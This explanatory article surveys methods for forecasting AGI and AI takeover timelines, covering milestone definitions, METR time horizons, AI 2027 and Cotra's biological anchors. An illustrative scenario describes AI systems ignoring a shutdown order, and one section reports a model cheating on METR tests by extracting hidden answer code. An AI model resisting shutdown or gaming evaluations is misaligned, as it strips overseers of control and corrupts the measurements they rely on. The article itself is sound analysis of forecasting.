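# Can the date of an AI takeover or a technological discontinuity be predicted?

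## What is being dated, and what a forecast of it says

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a decisive milestone, such as matching people across most intellectual work, changing the economy as much as industrialisation did, or taking power from humans. Academic researchers, AI companies, policy institutes and online forecasting communities all produce them, and their answers differ by decades. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the evidence and partly because they are dating different events. Some of the disagreement also arises because most forecasts reach the public as a single year, which leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

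An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control over humanity's future and humans cannot take it back. A technological discontinuity is a jump in some measure of technology far above its earlier trend. Researchers measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. If batteries improved as much in one year as they used to in twenty, that would be a discontinuity of about twenty years. Either event could happen without the other, and most published forecasts date milestones that might come before them rather than the events themselves.

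### The milestones

The best-known event that forecasters try to date is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work. Each forecaster sets the threshold differently. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" but, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note, doesn't specify which work qualifies or how much of it is "most". Their RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, collects eight definitions of AGI and related concepts. One requires a system to form and pursue complex goals without a human specifying the method. Another requires it to automate nearly all of AI research. A third grades systems against ten domains of human cognition, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored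 57 percent. A system could meet one of these definitions years before it met another.

Surveys of AI researchers use stricter wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which drew answers from 2,778 researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Full automation of labour (FAOL) comes when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, even though the two definitions sound nearly equivalent. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording concerns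 only what people could build. An older survey used HLMI for a much lower bar, the ability to carry out most professions as well as a typical human, so HLMI forecasts from different surveys may not refer to the same event.

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small nonprofit forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, divides the path more finely. The first major milestone is the automated coder, a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI. Next comes a system that makes the company's human researchers obsolete as well. Artificial superintelligence comes later, and its lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice their lead over the median professional.

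Transformative AI, unlike all of these, is defined by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described it as AI that changes civilisation at least as deeply as farming or industrialisation did. AI would also meet his more detailed test if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition, if it could perform, at about human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016, or if it drove the transition directly, through something like surveillance or autonomous weapons. He meant the term to be less restrictive than AGI, so a system that was superb at designing experiments but poor at everything else could qualify.

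Net predominance, the point at which AI systems together have more influence over events than humans do, has no agreed measure. Surveys cover related questions but don't measure it directly. Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, found that 82 percent of its experts expected AI to have a significantly larger role in daily life and key social systems within ten years, but that role could still be smaller than the human one. The centre's finding on AI and decisions combines influence, guidance and control in one answer, so it is hard to infer who would be in charge.

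An imagined history shows how far apart the dates can fall. In 2029 an AI company stops employing programmers because its system does all their work. By 2031 the system's successor can do most cognitive work as well as people can, and many call it AGI. In 2033 it designs a battery twenty years ahead of the trend. HLMI and FAOL arrive only in 2036, when robots become cheap and capable, because both include physical work. In 2039 economists agree that growth has changed as much as it did in the industrial revolution. Throughout this period banks, ministries and armies have been handing decisions to AI systems, and at some unrecorded moment those systems come to have more influence than people. The takeover becomes visible in 2042, thirteen years after programming was automated, when the systems ignore a shutdown order that no one can enforce. Forecasters who had predicted "advanced AI" for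 2029, 2031, 2036 and 2039 could all have been right.

Published forecasts also contain such gaps, and their lengths differ widely. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, runs from the present to AGI by 2027 and a takeover by 2030, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60 percent chance that it would follow within three, according to the AI Futures Project. The academics AI Impacts surveyed expected a slower sequence. Their median answer gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty.

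### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues sort these targets into three stages. The first is capability, when some system first has the ability in question, probably inside the company that developed it. The second is deployment, when companies build that capability into widely used products or routine work. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure.

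The delays between stages can be long. Factories in the United States adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, according to economic histories cited by Sarma and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must repeat this delay, since software spreads through the cloud almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help deploy itself. Nobody has measured the delay for AGI, so anyone forecasting when a capability will have consequences has to guess it.

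Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. A computer scientist may predict AGI by 2030 while an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be correct. Which stage matters depends on the decision. An education ministry can watch the labour market and adjust, but a security agency cannot wait for deployment, because a system able to help attack a power grid is dangerous while still in the laboratory.

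### The point of no return

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, argued in October 2020 that people trying to prevent a takeover should plan around the point of no return rather than the takeover itself. This is when they "lose the ability to significantly reduce" the risk, and it could come before machines hold any political power.

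He offered three examples. In the first, a company has built a superhuman agent and still keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to give it acceptable goals, rivals are about to build their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. Conquest might take years, but the outcome is already settled. In the second, many weak and narrow systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow development or keep AI out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good only at persuasion, but it damages public debate so badly that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

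If the point of no return can come before AGI, as in that last case, a forecast of AGI does not give even an earliest date for it. People also might not notice when it passes. The imagined history above has a visible end in 2042, but the chance to prevent that end might have passed in 2034, when an army made its command system too dependent on AI to switch the AI off.

The argument is hard to dispute as advice about planning, but the point of no return is a worse forecasting target than any of the milestones it is meant to correct. Its date depends on what people could still have done, which differs from one group to another. A small research group may lose its influence years before a government that can cut the power to data centres. Kokotajlo allows that influence may be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. Forecasters therefore tend to date something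 easier to recognise, such as the automated coder, and judge separately how much time it would leave to act.

### Reading a timeline

Once a forecaster has chosen a milestone, their timeline should give a probability for each year rather than a single date. This table shows an invented forecast in which someone at the end of 2026 has settled on a definition of AGI and spread 100 percentage points of probability over the future.

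| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2028 | 18% | 27% | 20% |
| 2029 | 14% | 41% | 19% |
| 2030 | 11% | 52% | 19% |
| 2031 | 8% | 60% | 17% |
| 2032 | 6% | 66% | 15% |
| 2033 | 5% | 71% | 15% |
| 2034 | 4% | 75% | 14% |
| 2035 | 3% | 78% | 12% |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 88% | about 6% |
| 2046–2065 | 6% | 94% | about 3% |
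| Later or never | 6% | | |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50 percent, is 2030. The distribution is lopsided because AGI cannot arrive before the forecast begins but could be delayed for decades, and the many small probabilities in later years push the median past the mode. So this forecaster can call 2028 the most likely year and still think there is a 73 percent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

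An interval describes the spread. The 80 percent interval here, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2028 to the early 2050s. A second forecaster could have the same median, 2030, but be certain that AGI will arrive between 2029 and 2031, most likely in 2030. The first forecaster sees a 27 percent chance of AGI before 2029 and a 22 percent chance that it comes after 2035 or never, while the second gives zero to each. The two should make quite different plans, but the median alone does not show the difference.

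The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet. The table puts 11 points of probability on 2030 and 41 on earlier years, so if AGI has not arrived before 2030, the hazard rate for that year is 11 divided by the remaining 59, or about 19 percent. The median also changes as years pass without AGI. If 2028 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves from 2030 to 2032, because the years before 2032 hold less than half of the remaining probability. The date moves even though the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything, so a later date is not by itself evidence of a bad forecast.

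AI 2027 shows how these distinctions can get lost in public. During the writing, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion (accelerating progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI) moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and because changing it would have been annoying, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That post, by one of the co-authors, suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* later gave 2027 as a "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding, but its headline was about the possible end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* then gave separate figures for the modal year and the median arrival date.

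The AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's December 2025 timeline had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. This wide range runs from five years before the median to more than fifty years after it.

One test of a forecaster's reliability is calibration, or how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About one in five of the events that a calibrated forecaster calls 20 percent likely will happen. AGI will arrive at most once under any given definition, so its arrival in 2028 would neither confirm nor refute a forecast that gave that year an 18 percent chance. Calibration can be measured only across many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks such forecasts.

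To predict the date in the sense most people intend, a forecast must be both calibrated and narrow enough to act on. A weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day. How narrow a forecast must be depends on the action. In 2016 Karnofsky thought the only defensible position was very high uncertainty, but his estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years was enough for him to make AI risk a funding priority. A government could not have used that estimate to decide which year to have emergency powers ready.

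There are six competing views on how far the date can be predicted. Some forecasters think it can be predicted from measured trends in what AI systems can do, others from the growth of computing power, and others from the pooled judgement of experts and experienced forecasters. More cautious people accept only wide ranges and base rates, which are how often comparable events have happened. Sceptics think nobody can know the date in advance. Others think the change will have no single date to predict.

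## The view that measured trends give a date

Some forecasters think that if a measure of AI ability has grown at a steady rate for years, and some value of that measure marks a milestone, then extending the trend gives the milestone's date. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, are poorly suited to this. Scores can't exceed 100 percent, new models often get close to that within a year or two, and nobody knows what score would show that AI could replace a company's programmers.

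METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed human working time as the scale instead. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reported that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Working time has no upper limit, and people have a rough sense of what a month's or a year's work involves, so a forecaster can name a target and count the doublings left. The AI Futures Project called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", a remark quoted in Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph*.

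### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues first assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster. To time the tasks, the researchers had skilled professionals with about five years' experience make more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, but for 21 tasks they had to estimate it themselves.

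AI agents, which are models equipped with tools for running code, then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 percent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so h is the 50 percent horizon. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and succeeds on 80 percent of tasks a fifth as long, or 24 minutes. Its predicted success rate is then 65 percent at one hour, 36 percent at four hours and 23 percent at eight.

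These percentages are averages over tasks that differ a lot in difficulty. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updates as it tests new systems, describes GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents also usually complete the tasks they finish several times faster than people do, so the horizon is not the time an agent spends working.

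The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that scale means a constant doubling time, which Kwa and colleagues estimated at 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks in the suite are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, and the slope hardly changes.

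In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The table combines the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates with later ones, and its estimate for GPT-2 comes from the original suite.

| AI model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
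| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The doubling time depends on the year the trend line starts. METR found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks. METR's old task suite had given 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Switching suites raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. All of these doubling times predate the correction and would be a little longer after it. By November 2026 the usual figure was about four months. *METR's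 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) also gives this rate.

### From a horizon to a date

Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away. The horizon would reach that length in late 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in autumn 2028 if it doubled every 131 days, and in early 2030 if it doubled every 196 days. The next table gives the dates for other targets, with the 80 percent horizon set at a fifth of the 50 percent horizon.

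| Target | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours), 50% success | 3.8 | early 2027 | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours), 50% success | 7.4 | late 2027 | autumn 2028 | early 2030 |
| One work-year, 80% success | 9.7 | mid-2028 | summer 2029 | spring 2031 |
| Ten work-years, 50% success | 10.7 | autumn 2028 | late 2029 | late 2031 |

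The best argument for this method is that the predicted date depends little on the threshold. Two forecasters might disagree by a factor of ten about how long a task an AI system must handle before it can replace programmers, but that is only 3.3 doublings, so their dates would differ by ten to 21 months. Likewise, if every horizon METR has published were ten times too long, the predicted dates would be less than two years later.

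The required reliability affects the predicted date more when it is high. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days. An employer might want 99 percent reliability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, explored a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive minute of a task, measured in human time. In this model, the success rate halves each time the task lengthens by one 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, that is about ten minutes. Raising the 99 percent horizon to 12 hours would take six more doublings, which is 18 months at the fastest rate and more than three years at the slowest. METR hasn't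 measured 99 percent horizons, because a few faulty tasks would dominate the result.

METR found that an exponential fitted the data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. A curve that eventually levels off would also look exponential early on, but the data can't show where it would level off until growth shows signs of slowing. METR has also found exponential trends in other kinds of work, though at different horizons. This is a respectable record for a forecasting tool, and it covers several changes in how companies build AI. But it doesn't explain why the growth is exponential, so it can't be used to predict when that might change.

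The doubling time is harder to choose. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend, a doubling every seven months, to a one-month horizon and got a central date of mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025, they got dates as early as the start of 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend fitted to seven models. The faster trend has been more accurate so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, admits that many of his early forecasts assumed a rate between the two trends and predicted progress that was too slow.

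The two-year interval covers only noise in the tasks, the runs and the choice of models. Kwa and colleagues said that most of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether their tasks resembled real work.

### From a horizon to superintelligence

Even if the forecast is right and an AI system can do a year of software work in 2028, a forecaster still has to say what follows. The AI Futures Project has tried to do this twice, first in the forecasts behind its AI 2027 scenario and then in the AI Futures Model that replaced them.

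The key milestone in AI 2027 was a superhuman coder, a system that could do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and in many copies at once. AI 2027 dated this milestone in two ways. One was to choose the 80 percent horizon such a coder would need and extend METR's trend to that length. The other was to estimate when AI would reach the top of a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, then add time for everything the benchmark left out, such as working in large codebases and coping without quick feedback.

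The forecasters had measured trends to extend only as far as the superhuman coder. For each later step towards superintelligence, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help, then divided that time by how much they thought AI would multiply the pace of research. If a step would take people five years and AI makes research 25 times faster, the step takes about ten weeks. This method shrinks long gaps between milestones to months, but both the time estimates and the multipliers come from the forecasters' judgement.

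The AI Futures Model of December 2025 relates the horizon to effective compute rather than to calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. The AI Futures Project says it uses METR's horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The date then depends on how fast effective compute grows. The horizon grows more slowly than its past trend if companies run short of money or chips, and faster if AI speeds up the search for better algorithms.

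After coding, the model covers research taste, the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running, and then the intelligence explosion itself. This structure is better than dividing one guess by another, because the speed-up comes gradually and feeds back into the date. But the model still needs a numerical estimate of research taste, and nobody has data on that comparable to METR's seven years of time-horizon measurements.

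#### Growth faster than exponential

Both forecasts allow for doublings that get shorter. AI 2027's version assumed that each doubling would take 10 percent less time than the last. If the first takes D days, the next takes 0.9D and the one after that 0.81D, and the whole endless series adds up to

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

Infinitely many doublings would therefore take only ten times as long as the first. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and the first doubling takes 89 days, the horizon would pass a work-year in mid-2027 and become infinite in July 2028. If the first doubling takes 196 days, the horizon would pass a work-year around the end of 2028 and become infinite in mid-2031.

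An infinite horizon has a sensible meaning. The horizon is the length of task at which an AI system's success rate falls to one half. A system that could match skilled people on tasks of any length might never fall that low, and Kwa and colleagues accept that AGI could have an infinite horizon in this technical sense. There is also an intuitive case that each doubling of the horizon would take less time than the last. Someone who can run a one-year project probably needs few new skills to run a two-year one, while going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may require learning a lot.

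Evidence that the acceleration has begun is weaker. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of a curve that keeps steepening or a single change from one steady rate to another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, so getting from three minutes to 30 is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's scale counts both as a tenfold gain.

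The best models crossed that easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration, but not the growth since then, all of which came beyond the easy stretch. In just under a year, the horizon rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 100 days. The recent speed seems to be real, but it is unclear whether it is still increasing.

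Progress was also slower than AI 2027's steeper curve predicted. In the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted that GPT-5 had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, and a reader pointed out that the curve required four hours by the end of that year. AI did not reach four hours until early 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview.

#### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of AI 2027's timelines forecast, aimed mainly at its steepening curve. The curve reaches infinity after ten times the first doubling time, whatever the starting point, so present ability has almost no effect on the date, and measurements of that ability give the forecast little support. With a first doubling of 131 days, an AI system that starts with a 12-second horizon reaches a work-year only 14 months later than one that starts at 12 hours, though its starting horizon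 is 3,600 times shorter. Under ordinary exponential growth, the gap would be more than four years.

titotal found problems elsewhere in the model too. The authors had assumed that AI was already speeding up research by a growing amount, but running that assumption backwards gave a past that did not match METR's data. In the benchmark method, they had fitted a curve to past scores and then written code that ignored it. titotal also objected that a graph the authors had shared publicly did not show the curve their model used.

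Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted and corrected several of the errors but defended the steepening curve. He argued that if AI is ever to match people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, which cannot happen in finite time under exponential growth. He also said that the team's forecasts had always relied on judgement as well as on the model.

The defence shows that growth must become faster than exponential at some point, if AI of that kind arrives at all. It doesn't show that this has started or that 10 percent is the right figure, and forecasting the automated coder requires only a long horizon, not an infinite one. Titotal's argument was stronger on that point. The critique is weaker against the plain exponential, which depends on present ability in the way titotal wanted.

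### How the authors' dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates both earlier and later. A scenario's year can differ from its authors' median forecasts, so the two need to be tracked separately. AI 2027 kept the year Kokotajlo considered most likely, although his median had already moved to 2028.

By December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. In spring 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, and Lifland made his own earlier by a similar amount, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A later update that year made the dates slightly earlier still. The AI Futures Project said it had become somewhat more confident in the dates because its model and evidence had improved.

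In November 2026 METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. Kokotajlo then wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The AI Futures Project published new dates at about the same time. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with the project and put the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50 percent. His disagreement implies that the project thought it more likely than not.

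Press reports have often confused these figures. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January, but 2027 was the scenario's year, not his median. The article later gives 2034 for superintelligence and the early 2030s for autonomous coding. It also leaves out the spring revision, six months before the article, in which he brought his dates forward.

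Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but the size of these revisions still gives a fair idea of how precise the method is. In little more than a year, Kokotajlo's expected dates moved later and then earlier again, each time by a year or more, though the total can't be calculated exactly because the milestones changed. Some of the movement also came from changes in measurement rather than in AI itself. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* listed the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 first among its reasons, and a large part of that switch was a change in which tasks METR used.

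### The test suite is at its ceiling

Anyone extending the trend now starts from its least reliable measurements. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Its 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from under three hours to more than 12. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, and a work-year is 125 times as long as that.

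Better models have also cheated on the tests. When METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

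METR has responded by building harder tests. In the title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also concedes that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Harder tests are the right kind of response, but longer tasks bring back the old difficulty, since hiring several experts to spend months on each one would be slow and very expensive.

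Other forecasters fill the gap with a broader index. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, and a rise of about five points has accompanied each doubling of the 80 percent horizon. According to the technology writer Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Todd used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models could handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate is a useful stopgap, but the five-point rule comes from models that METR could still measure. Applying it to stronger models assumes that the relationship continues, which is what is in dispute.

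### Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work

Few jobs resemble METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions, require no knowledge of a particular project and have answers that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues tested the difference on changes to METR's own software and found that outside contractors took five to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would predict. By that measure, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours of an experienced employee's work.

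They replied that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. They based this on scoring their longer tasks for 16 features of messy work, such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. If the finding holds in general, messiness delays the date by a fixed number of doublings, and the method can still give one. However, even the messiest tasks in the suite were tidy enough for a program to score, so the test covered only less messy tasks.

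Naam argues from company data that the problem is much worse. He calculates that AI reaches 80 percent success on real work only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A constant gap of 33 times would delay the predicted date by five doublings, or 15 months at the 89-day rate. But Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. A growing gap would mean that the trend's slope is wrong as well as its level.

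OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. By October the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

These two accounts are compatible because the trend depends on the success rate chosen. A logistic curve like METR's, fitted to OpenAI's figures for each month, puts the 50 percent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. If these trends continue, the 50 percent horizon will reach a work-year in late 2030 and the 80 percent horizon in the late 2040s. Neither date is trustworthy, because each rests on four numbers and the 80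 percent figures lie well outside the success rates OpenAI reported. Still, the two horizons grew together in METR's tests but seem not to have done so in this real work. If that pattern persists, a forecaster can't choose a convenient success rate and then just add a few months to account for higher reliability.

An automated coder can be less reliable if its work is easy to check. A company can use an agent that fails half the time if a program catches the failures, but not if the failures are bad choices of research direction that take months to show. The AI Futures Model includes a stage after coding that depends on this kind of judgement. METR's November update included some tasks that test it. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.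 One round of results is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at such work, and a forecaster would need several years of results to date the intelligence explosion by extending a trend line.

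## The view that computing power gives a date

Extending METR's trend requires a test that still works on the best AI systems. Other forecasters avoid that problem by estimating how much computing power it would take to train an AI system that can do what people do, then working out when a company will be able to afford it. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote AI 2027, argues that events have supported the premise, because AI's improvement since 2020 has come from giant data centres and more efficient algorithms.

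The best-known forecast of this kind is by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She released it in 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that many of its numbers were still changing. She was forecasting the arrival of transformative AI, which she pictured as a system able to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research.

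### Biological anchors

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so Cotra used biology as a guide. She assumed that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP (single arithmetic operations) per second. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is her lifetime anchor. OpenAI had just trained GPT-3 with about a third of that amount, and GPT-3 was far from human level, which suggests that the anchor is too low.

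The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, counts the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that have ever lived. Most animals are tiny, so Cotra treated the average one as a nematode worm, whose nervous system does about 10⁴ FLOP per second. If 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, over roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three anchors between these extremes assume that developers train a neural network that does somewhat more computation than a brain, about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. The cost of training is then

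FLOP per second × number of training examples × seconds per example

Cotra's median for the number of examples was 22 trillion. The last term, the effective horizon length, is how long the system must work before it gets feedback. It is about a second for a language model predicting the next word, but could be a year for a system learning to run a company. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the total is about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much computation. The genome anchor instead sets the size of the network by the amount of information in human DNA.

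| Anchor | Basis | Approximate FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴, before adjustments | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | Network about as large as the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
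| Evolution | All animal nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The figures for the three horizons are rough values from the formula above. The weights add up to 90 percent. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra reserved the other 10 percent in case every anchor was far too low. David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in April 2020, objected mainly to combining different anchors in this way.

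Cotra then projected how much computation a company could afford. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and expected this to double every two and a half years. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it approached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed about every two and a half years. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year was the share of her weighted distribution that fell within what a company could afford by then. Her forecast is for when someone could afford to train the system, and building it could take longer.

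Her median was about 2050, with a 15 percent chance by 2036. In August 2022, her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35 percent. Part of the change came from correcting her figure for how much computing power a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low. At the growth rates in her report, that correction moves the date about two and a half years earlier. But the reason she listed first was that she now thought a system that automated most AI research would be enough, because it would soon help produce the remaining capabilities. She also thought such a system could learn mostly from short tasks, so she gave more weight to the anchors that required less computing power.

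Much of the ten-year move therefore came from changes in the target and in Cotra's judgement, not from new data on computing. She acknowledged that she had a reason to move too little, because a large revision would make people doubt her earlier work, and that she also felt pressure towards short timelines, because most of her friends already believed in them. She has since given a median of 2031 or 2032, though for a weaker milestone.

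### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, does without the brain. It relies on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past AI models that relate the computation used in training to how well a model predicts text. Imagine a judge who reads a text word by word and must decide whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The better the model predicts human writing, the less evidence each word provides, and the more words the judge needs:

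words needed = evidence required / (model's prediction error − lowest possible error)

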